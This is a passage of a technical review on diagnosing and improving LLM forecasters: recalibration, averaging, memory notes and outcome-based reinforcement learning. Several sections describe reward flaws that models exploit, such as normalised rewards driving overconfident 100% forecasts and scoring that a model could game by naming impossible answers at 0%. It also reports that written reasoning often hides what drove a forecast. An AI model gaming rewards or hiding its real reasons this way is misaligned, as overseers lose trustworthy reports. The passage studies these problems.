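Small contests can reward forecasters for distorting their probabilities, even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five numerical questions and 30 other entrants. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, versus about 10% for a random entrant. Distorting one answer raised the forecaster's chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are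 probably slightly overstated, because each is the best result from many simulated distortions. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helped much less.

Forecasters who choose their questions can also improve their average score by avoiding difficult ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect that average to get worse after answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

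### Testing the winner again

The most direct way to check whether the top-scoring forecaster was lucky is to test it again in a different period. An even-odds gamble succeeds half the time, but four gambles on unrelated events all succeed only one time in 16. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecast dates have to change as well as the resolution dates. If a system makes all its forecasts before the 2024 election, a single correct guess about who will win can help it on questions about 2025, 2026 and 2027.

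Developers also need a stricter standard when they run many tests. If they compare 20 useless corrections with the old system, each at the 5% level and on separate questions, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests p must be below 0.0025. In Wilson's survey of bot makers, four of 33 features of their systems, such as which model they used, were associated with tournament scores at p < 0.05, but none was still significant after an adjustment for the 33 tests.

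With 20 tests, the stricter standard requires almost twice as many questions as a single test would to keep 80% power. A developer can avoid needing the extra questions by choosing one correction in advance, writing down the score and the new questions that will be used to judge it, and then testing only that correction.

### Looking for the cause of the errors

Once a developer has good reason to think a forecaster is faulty, the next step is to find out where it goes wrong, usually by splitting its errors by topic, horizon and probability range. If the forecasts are poor only for elections, the system may be missing polls. If they are too high only for short horizons, it may be ignoring how little time is left. If events it rates above 80% happen too rarely whatever the topic, it is overconfident.

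Dividing questions by topic, horizon and probability soon leaves too few in each group. Five topics, three horizons and four ranges of probability make 60 groups, so 300 questions leave an average of five in each. If a developer tests every group at the 5% level, about three will look faulty even if the forecaster is perfect. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −5.0 against the professionals on multiple-choice questions, its worst result for any question type. But there were only nine such questions, and if scores on them varied as much as scores on the rest, the margin of error was at least 12 points either way. It is safer to look for patterns in half of the questions and check them on the other half.

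Developers also have to define the groups using only what was known when the forecast was made. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 30% chance and 30 of them happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a developer who studies only the 30 events that happened will find that the forecaster underestimated every one. For the same reason, a developer who finds that many of the worst misses relied on threats also needs to look up the successful forecasts that relied on them.

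Splitting questions by whether the forecaster's sources mention the correct answer can separate bad research from bad judgment. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on questions with short written answers. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles it was given mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A difference this large is clearly not luck, and it suggests that better searches would help. But some answers are missing from the news because nobody expected them, so better searches wouldn't remove the whole gap.

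### False memories

Another possible cause is that the model misremembers what happened in similar cases. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, gave four leading models 1,300 Polymarket questions that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. Each model had to give a probability, state whether it remembered the event, and give the outcome if it did. For each question, the researchers then found the ten most similar questions and counted how many of their outcomes the model had remembered correctly, partly correctly, wrongly or not at all.

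A model's errors were larger on questions where it had misremembered the ten similar cases. Each additional false memory was associated with a squared error about 0.020 higher than a memory with the right outcome but some wrong details. Each additional case the model didn't remember was associated with an increase of only 0.007. Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize reducing false memories over adding knowledge.

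The evidence for that advice is weak. These questions had resolved before the models' training cutoffs, so a model that made a large error may have misremembered the question itself rather than been misled about the future by a false memory of another event. Scarce training data on a subject could also cause both the false memories and the poor answers.

The researchers also collected 1,350 questions that had no outcomes yet, so they measured how far the models' forecasts were from the market price. Models with better memories of similar cases were closer to the price by two measures (p = 0.008 and p = 0.003). A third measure and a comparison within topics showed no significant relationship (p = 0.38 and p = 0.64). A stronger test would correct a model's false memories before it forecasts, then check whether its Brier score improves on new questions.

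### Probabilities inside the model

A model's stated probability can also poorly reflect information the model has. Sarfati and colleagues left a language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. They trained it on past answers to estimate the chance that a new answer was correct.

On 3,020 answers to test questions, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities that Eternis-Forecaster stated. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the probe gave the right answer the higher probability 75.6% of the time, and the model did so 75.8% of the time. The fault was therefore mainly in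 the size of the probabilities the model stated.

The probe also reduced the calibration error of two general-purpose models with no special training for these questions, from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. For Eternis-Forecaster, the gains were smaller on questions from other news sources. The error fell from 0.089 to 0.064 for Sky Sports and from 0.178 to 0.140 for Al Jazeera.

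The comparison favours the probe because it had learned from thousands of past answers, while the stated probabilities were uncorrected. A simple rule that lowers the model's high probabilities might do as well as the probe. A separate experiment used mathematics problems and a model trained to state its confidence accurately. The corrected stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

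The study also suggests caution in diagnosing errors from a model's written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time and ran Eternis-Forecaster again. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. Someone reading the reasoning would have had little chance of noticing that the article mattered.

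Removing evidence is therefore a better test of what caused a forecast than reading the explanation. For the Nigerian lecturers' strike, a developer could delete the union president's statement from the saved pages and rerun the system several times. If the forecast stayed near 72%, the statement probably did not cause the error, and an instruction to discount threats would be unlikely to fix it.

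## Which errors can be corrected without retraining the model?

A developer can correct some faults without changing the language model inside the forecaster. If its probabilities are regularly too high, the developer can lower them with simple arithmetic. The developer can also give the model written notes about mistakes it made on similar questions, or average several forecasts to reduce random variation.

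### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a forecaster's probabilities by a rule fitted to its past errors. The usual rule, Platt scaling, works on log-odds:

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the rule can shift and stretch them without ever producing a probability above 100%. The rule is

p′ = σ(a + b · logit p),

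where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The number a moves every forecast towards Yes or towards No. If b is below 1, forecasts move closer together, and if it is above 1 they move further apart. The developer finds the a and b that give the best log score on a set of resolved questions, then applies the same two numbers to every new forecast.

In the earlier 100-question example, events forecast at 80% happened 60% of the time and the 20% forecasts were right. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so the rule has to satisfy

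a + 1.386b = 0.405 and a − 1.386b = −1.386.

This gives a ≈ −0.49 and b ≈ 0.65, and the Brier score on those questions falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The rule changes a new forecast of 90% to 72% and one of 50% to 38%. The correction at 50% is a guess, because none of the resolved questions had a forecast of 50%.

The improvement on the old questions is weak evidence that the correction works, because the developer chose a and b to fit those questions. Even if the forecaster had been perfectly calibrated, chance would have moved the observed frequencies slightly away from 80% and 20%. A rule fitted to those frequencies would improve the score on the 100 old questions by about 0.003 on average and worsen the score on new questions by the same amount. The developer therefore has to confirm the gain on questions that resolve later.

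In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested it on 1,614 questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129.

On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, the method worsened the Brier score of another model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.238 to 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. This may be because the value of a partly reflects how often the old questions resolved Yes, and that rate was different on Kalshi.

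Platt scaling with a positive slope b keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. In Dai and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4, the event that happened had a higher probability than the one that didn't in 72.3% of pairs, both before and after the correction.

### Towards the extremes or away from them

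If events forecast at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the forecasts should move towards 50%. If they happen 90% of the time, each forecast should move towards the nearer of 0% and 100%, which forecasters call extremizing.

Combined forecasts often need extremizing, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who had seen both pieces would say 84%. The case for extremizing is weaker when the forecasts come from repeated runs of one model, because those runs probably use much of the same news.

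A model's forecasts may also be too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which ten copies of a model research each question separately. Alur and colleagues found that the forecasts of the model, OpenAI's o3, tended to drift towards 50%. When asked whether a swimming record would stand for another month, it first estimated 98%, then lowered this to 97% to allow for unknowns. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this drift. Changing the instructions did little to reduce it, so they multiply the log-odds of the final forecast by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

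In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the benchmark. This fixed value did better than Platt scaling fitted to an older set of questions, which improved the score only to 0.1104.

Moving forecasts away from 50% helps only if they are too cautious. Changing 60% to 67% improves the expected score only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time. The correction makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% less accurate.

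Language models may not be the only forecasters that are too cautious. The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same benchmark also scored best when multiplied by about 1.72. This result is at least as consistent with the argument about combining separate evidence as with a flaw introduced by training.

Dai and colleagues asked each model directly for a probability and found the opposite fault, overconfidence. The two results are compatible, because averaging ten runs pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, and the studies also used different models and questions. Developers therefore can't safely reuse another system's correction. They have to use their own system's resolved forecasts to decide whether to make its probabilities more or less extreme, and the answer may change with a new model.

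### A correction that reads the question

Platt scaling treats all 80% forecasts alike. Dai and colleagues built a correction, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, that can treat them differently because it reads the question along with the original forecast. The calibrator is a second, much smaller language model with about a billion parameters. It works with any forecaster because it needs nothing from the forecaster except its answer.

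Its output is a Beta distribution over possible probabilities. The average of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have an average of 60%, but the first has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the second 20.

Training on outcomes alone can't determine which of these the calibrator should choose, because the log score depends only on the average. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts for Metaculus questions and the spread of prices over time for Polymarket. The calibrator mixes five Beta distributions, so it can represent a crowd split into opposing camps.

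The researchers compared it with simpler corrections and with versions of the same models that other teams had trained specifically for forecasting. The table gives Brier scores on the 1,614 later questions. Isotonic regression is similar to Platt scaling but more flexible, because it can follow any curve that never moves a higher forecast below a lower one.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
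| Original model | 0.185 | 0.158 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Trained for forecasting, uncorrected | 0.157 | 0.137 |
| Trained for forecasting, with the calibrator | 0.136 | 0.132 |

Most of the improvement comes from corrections that don't depend on the question. The calibrator improves on isotonic regression by only 0.004, though it also improves discrimination slightly. For Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 72.3% to 74.2%.

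The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models trained for forecasting. The calibrator learned from 7,824 earlier questions on the same two platforms, while those models learned mostly or entirely from questions generated from news articles. When every version uses the calibrator, the specialised training improves the Brier score by only 0.001, although it still helps with ranking.

Some of the calibrator's skill may come from learned patterns in these platforms' questions. When Dai and colleagues withheld the original forecast, the small model scored 0.140 from the question alone, better than Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected 0.146. The calibrator still carried over to Kalshi better than Platt scaling did, improving Qwen3-32B's score there from 0.238 to 0.228.

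Forecasts with a wide spread had larger errors on average, so the spread is useful as a warning. The confidence levels given in the models' answers were a poor guide to error.

### Written notes on past errors

A developer can also store lessons as text. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts questions into narrow categories and keeps two sets of notes on each. The first set lists the factors that matter in that category and, for each one, the evidence to check, its usual effect on the probability and the ways it has misled forecasts. The second gives advice on calibration, such as how confident to be when the evidence conflicts.

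For a question about next week's app-store rankings, useful notes would include instructions to consider recent changes in rank, advertising and competitors' movements. They would also caution against relying on an app's fame, which is weak evidence of a change within a week.

When a batch of questions resolves, the model analyses each one again using later evidence. It compares this analysis with its original reasoning and revises the notes. It tries to keep lessons that recur across questions and discard those that fit only one event.

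With GPT-5-mini, the notes improved the average Brier score over four weeks from 0.241 to 0.187 on FutureX and from 0.150 to 0.075 on Prophet Arena. (These scores use Brier's original formula, which gives twice the usual value on yes-or-no questions.) Chang and colleagues had used the first of those weeks to choose how many rounds of revision to run, so these averages are biased in favor of the notes. Six later weeks of FutureX questions provide a better test. The average over those weeks improved from 0.227 to 0.196, and the version with notes did better every week.

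Most of the gain came from the initial notes. A version that never updated them scored 0.203 on FutureX and 0.083 on Prophet Arena. How the notes are organised also seems to matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on both benchmarks with three of four general-purpose memory systems than with no memory.

The size of the improvement is open to doubt. The backtests relied on date limits to keep later information out of searches, and a model that knows what to look for may find more leaked pages. Chang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini evidence from after the outcome, and on Prophet Arena it scored 0.109, worse than the 0.075 it scored with notes and no such evidence. They suggest that hindsight makes the model overconfident, but the result is hard to explain if the later evidence contained the answers.

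It is also hard to tell whether a particular revision of the notes is an improvement. Chang and colleagues held back a fifth of one week's FutureX questions to compare notes after one, two and three rounds of revision. One round did best on those questions, scoring 0.142 (lower is better), but worst the following week, scoring 0.240 against 0.209 for two rounds. The researchers attribute the reversal to changes in topic from week to week, though with so few held-back questions it could also be due to chance.

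A much smaller test had mixed results. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route over three consecutive weeks in January 2026. A numerical model made the initial forecast, and a language model revised it. After each week, the system recorded how far sales had differed from the initial forecast.

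In the second week, the average error was 13.2% with this memory and 12.4% without it. In the third week, memory reduced the error from 8.0% to 5.2%. The records showed sales 2.5% above the initial forecast in the first week and 18% above it in the second, so by the third week they gave good reason to revise the forecast upwards. Two comparisons on one air route can't establish whether memory helps in general.

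### Averaging

Averaging forecasts helps because the Brier score penalises large errors heavily. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 90% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.15² = 0.0225, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasts do on average, and averaging gains nothing when they are identical.

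On the 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run of Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1182 (lower is better), and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. The median did about equally well. When a language model read all ten forecasts and tried to work out a better answer, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because it gave outliers too much weight. It scored 0.1125 as a supervisor that looked for disagreements, ran new searches to settle them and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident. That improvement of 0.0015 over the mean could easily be luck.

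A weaker forecaster can still improve an average if its errors differ from those of the stronger one. On 1,610 questions drawn from 322 prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A combination with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106.

Adding forecasters soon stops helping if they make similar errors. This could explain why, in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, teams of two bots did about as well as teams of ten. If the bots are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two of them removes 10% of the squared error that comes from misjudging the probabilities. Averaging ten removes 18%, and no number of bots can remove more than 20%. Teams larger than ten did worse, probably because the added bots were weaker.

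### What bot makers changed

Several makers of tournament bots told Metaculus which corrections they had tried and dropped. One abandoned both extremizing and its opposite halfway through the season because they seemed to do more harm than good. Another gave up on extremizing too. A maker who had Claude Opus combine the forecasts found it no more reliable than their median. Another replaced 13 specialised roles, including a proponent and an opponent, with two models and reported better results than in the autumn.

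Some of the worst misses came from misreading the question. One bot lost 90 points because its instructions didn't say that Metaculus questions assume the event has not already happened. Adding this to the instructions fixes the error on every later question, which adjusting the bot's probabilities could not have done. Other bot makers blamed missing information, such as the latest value of a statistic. One maker thought the most useful change was to give the model a base rate before it saw any news and limit how far it could move from that figure.

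Few of these makers had tested their changes one at a time. The wider survey by Metaculus can only suggest what to test next, because none of the 33 features was statistically significant after correction. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with a high score (0.42). Checking similar questions or markets, scraping web pages and spending more hours on development also looked promising.

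Across 41 bots, extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with the score, but the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.56 to 0.01, includes zero. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that extremizing lowered the scores, because makers of weak bots may be more inclined to try it. Averaging several forecasts also had a negative correlation with the score (−0.19), although it improved accuracy in Alur and colleagues' direct comparison.

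Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* recommends working on research, especially web scraping, more than on reasoning. That is a reasonable guess about where the remaining errors are, but the survey only weakly supports it.

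## Does training on outcomes make a model forecast better?

Recalibration, written notes and averaging leave the language model unchanged. A developer can also train the model on resolved questions. In published tests, this has usually made small models forecast better, but nearly all of those tests were backtests.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model reads a question and some news from before the forecast date, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. It does this several times, typically between four and 16, and the answers differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Each attempt earns a reward of

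−(p − y)²,

which is the Brier score of that one forecast with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model forecasts the same event three times, at 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.19. The 80% attempt is 0.15 above the average and the 40% attempt is 0.17 below it. The adjustment normally applies to everything the model wrote, so it makes both the 80% forecast and the reasoning that led to it more likely, without anyone having to judge whether that reasoning was good.

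The Brier score suits training on outcomes because it is proper and, unlike the log score, limits the penalty for a single confident miss. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes experiments by Mantic, a forecasting company, in which training was more stable with the Brier score.

### An early result

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. In a second run, they added 100,000 questions that a program had generated. They tested the trained models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

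| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on the 10,000 market questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained with the generated questions added, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training therefore closed about two fifths of the gap to the market. Some of that improvement may come from combining seven forecasts, which the untrained model didn't do. The effect is probably small, because another version trained on the larger set scored 0.192 without combining forecasts. The trained model also beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202, but o1 is now several generations old.

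Recalibration can also improve probabilities and takes less computation than training. Dai and colleagues found that specialised training added almost nothing to the Brier score once they applied their calibrator to every model. Turtel and colleagues didn't compare their model with a recalibrated version of the untrained one, but their figures suggest that training improved more than just calibration. If the stated probabilities were off by the same amount everywhere, Murphy's calibration error would have fallen from 0.089² to 0.062², or by about 0.004, out of a total Brier score improvement of 0.025. Calibration's share could be larger if a few groups of forecasts had very large errors.

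The researchers also simulated betting one share on every test question, for the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it if below. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, even though the model was less accurate than the market. This can happen if the model's disagreements with the price contain some information that the price lacks. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. The simulation assumed that a bettor could always trade within one cent of the last price, which may be optimistic for markets with few traders.

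### How a common training rule produces overconfidence

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which became popular for training models on mathematics. It subtracts the average reward for the question from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards:

adjusted reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

The division puts all questions on the same scale, which keeps training stable. For probabilities, it also removes the reason not to be overconfident.

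Take an event with a true chance of 90%, and suppose the model makes two attempts, one at 90% and one at 100%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | 100% attempt, mean subtracted | 100% attempt, also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.1 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.005 | +0.8 |

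With only the mean subtracted, the 100% forecast loses slightly on average, as it should, because its rare loss is 19 times its usual gain. The division makes the loss and the gain the same size, so training pushes the model towards whichever forecast scores better more often. This is the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten.

With more than two attempts the arithmetic is less stark, but the bias remains. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a very simple model on simulated events in 20 categories, each with its own true frequency. The model could forecast any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. After training with the division, it forecast 99% for every category with a frequency above one half and 1% for every category below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

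Bereket and Leskovec found the same thing with a real language model that predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Both experiments used the log score as the reward, but they calculated that the Brier score produces a similar bias.

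In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Many market questions have nearly certain answers, so a high share of extreme forecasts can be justified, but some of these forecasts clearly weren't. For example, the model gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although it had described the probability as only "almost zero" in its reasoning.

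With the division removed, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues reduced this by adding penalties for it. In the larger run with these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

### Rewarding answers as well as probabilities

Training on yes-or-no questions can easily reinforce bad reasoning, because random guesses are right half the time when the answers are evenly balanced. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with short written answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025, because a model is much less likely to get a name right by luck.

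These questions need a different reward. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. If the reward were only the Brier score of q, the model could name someone who had no chance, say 0% and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the average reward is c². The best strategy is therefore to choose the likeliest answer and state its true probability. The log score doesn't work in this formula. An honest answer with a 30% chance would average −0.31, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong.

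Damani and colleagues tested the reward on questions about facts and mathematics. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on a set of factual questions, with about the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. These questions already had answers, so the results are about a model's confidence in what it knows and can work out. That confidence may be easier to train than judgement about the future.

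When Chandak and colleagues used this reward for forecasting, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This happened because the reward barely favours an unlikely guess over "Unknown", which scores zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, scores an average of 0.0025. They added a second point for correct answers, which raises the average to c + c², or 0.0525 for the same guess. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved without harming calibration. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's probabilities scored lower than stating 0% every time would have.

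The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another removed those that were ambiguous or didn't follow from the article, which left about 52,000. The trained model, which has eight billion weights, scored better than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions from May to August 2025. These test questions came from five news outlets that weren't used for the training questions.

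### The problem of luck

A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a forecast was good. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 70% in one attempt and 50% in another. The 50% forecast gets a higher reward whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test how randomness in outcomes affects training. Levy rewarded one small model for coming close to the right answer, and another for coming close to a random outcome drawn by treating the answer as a percentage chance. If the answer was 60, the outcome was 100 with a probability of 60%, and otherwise 0. After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right. The one trained on random outcomes got about 65%, no better than a third model rewarded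 only for using the right format (67.5%).

Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, and they ended up answering 50% every time. In an October 2026 note, Levy regrets dividing rewards by their spread, which weakens the results of outcome-based training. Dividing this way rewards extreme answers, so it could explain some of the failure on arithmetic, but it doesn't obviously explain why the models always answered 50%. Turtel and colleagues' success suggests that training on outcomes can work with a larger model and many more questions.

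One way to reduce the noise is to reward the model for matching a market price. If the price is 70% and roughly right, a forecast of 70% always scores better than one of 50%. Levy used prices from Polymarket's 512 busiest markets and gave the models short news summaries. Each forecast received the log score it would earn on average if the market price were the true probability, with higher scores being better. Training improved the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from −1.66 to −0.42, and that of a model with 3 billion from −0.98 to −0.31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62.

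These scores measure agreement with the market, and a model trained this way gets no reward for forecasting more accurately than the market price. It could still be useful on questions that have no market. Four of the 512 summaries revealed the exact or nearly exact price, but Levy calculates that this could change the difference between two models' scores by at most 0.039.

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding the model based on the game's outcome failed, partly because outcomes are noisy. Rewarding it for matching how often teams had won from similar positions made it as well calibrated as the betting market. However, a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score as the trained model. The method also needs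 many similar past cases, which exist for football but not for most political disputes.

### Whether the reasoning improves too

If many rewards depend on luck, training may teach a model to write persuasive reasons for lucky guesses. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training corrupted the model's written reasoning. They avoided this by having the model answer without reasoning, or by training it only on the probability, not the reasoning. With the second method, the forecast still followed from the reasoning.

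Sarfati and colleagues found signs that reasoning adds little to the forecasts of a model trained on outcomes. They compared the answers a 32-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster gave immediately with those it gave after reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. Its stated confidence hardly changed, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it just 4% of the time.

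This doesn't prove that the reasoning is a rationalisation, because the model may have weighed the evidence while processing the news articles, before it wrote anything. It also doesn't show that training on outcomes caused the pattern, since other language models may behave the same way. A user who needs only a probability can get a good forecast even if the explanation is poor. Bereket and Leskovec warn that calibrated predictions don't imply careful reasoning about uncertainty.

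Models trained on outcomes can also give too much weight to misleading news. Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by another language model, to the news for each of 489 questions. Eternis-Forecaster's forecast followed the false article on about 84% of the questions. In another case, a news summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down under a market's rules, so one of Levy's trained models gave this a 100% chance when the market price was 0.6%.

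### Learning answers from later events

One training question can reveal the answer to another. Suppose a model trains on a June question that mentions a new law, and then on a March question about whether parliament will pass it. The model can earn a high reward on the March question by remembering the law, without learning to forecast. Turtel and colleagues therefore presented the questions in date order and used each one only once. They report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, because the model in effect "learns the future".

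The order of the training questions may matter less than repetition. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. Each of their questions came from a separate news article, so most may have provided little information about the others.

A question can also contain its own answer. Of the generated questions that Chandak and colleagues selected, more than 40% initially did. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After removing such questions and applying their other filters, they got a better model from 10,000 questions than from 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

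Mantic's training data may have leaked information about the outcomes of its test questions. The company trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested it on tournament questions from the second quarter of 2025, so some of the training material dates from after the test questions had resolved. Levy also failed to separate training and test questions by date, but says that in later experience this hasn't affected results. Neither experiment measured the effect.

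### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, so most researchers train on events that have already happened but came after the model's training cutoff. The next language model will have a later cutoff, so the developer will have to collect new questions and train again.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on live questions that resolved within a day. Every evening, a program turned information from 72 websites into 500 questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84 to 85°F. Three models, each with three to eight billion weights, searched the web and made forecasts. The following evening, the program looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and adjusted the models.

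On average, the program couldn't find an outcome in time for 36% of the questions, and it discarded them. That left roughly 2,600 questions over the eight days of training. Discarding questions this way also skewed the training towards events whose results appear promptly, such as temperatures and prices, and away from those whose results are delayed or disputed.

### Live questions and new subjects

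Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gains hold on live questions. They saved each model after every day of training, then gave all the versions the same 500 questions on the same day, so the later versions had no newer information to search. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training. The models also improved on a separate live test over five days. That test included multiple-choice and numerical questions, although the models had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

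These results cover only next-day forecasts by small models. The models could also find betting odds in their searches, so part of the improvement may come from learning to copy those odds.

The evidence on larger models and longer horizons comes from backtests. On the Metaculus tournament questions, Mantic's training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability on the actual outcome from 65% to 69%, and it put the model level with the best general models available at the time. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points, and the model never reached the score of the untrained model that had them. A developer with limited time may therefore gain more from better research, as the tournament entrants also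 suspected. Mantic's strong results in live tournaments in 2025 came from models without this training.

Results are mixed on kinds of questions the model wasn't trained on. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting training also improved calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and science. But training only on questions with written answers did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they included 2,000 of those in the final training. Damani and colleagues trained a model on one set of factual questions. Its calibration error on six other sets was 0.21, which was better than the untrained model's 0.40 but far worse than its own 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on.

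Eternis-Forecaster shows a similar decline. On a measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 76% on the usual test questions and 59% on questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside its training data.

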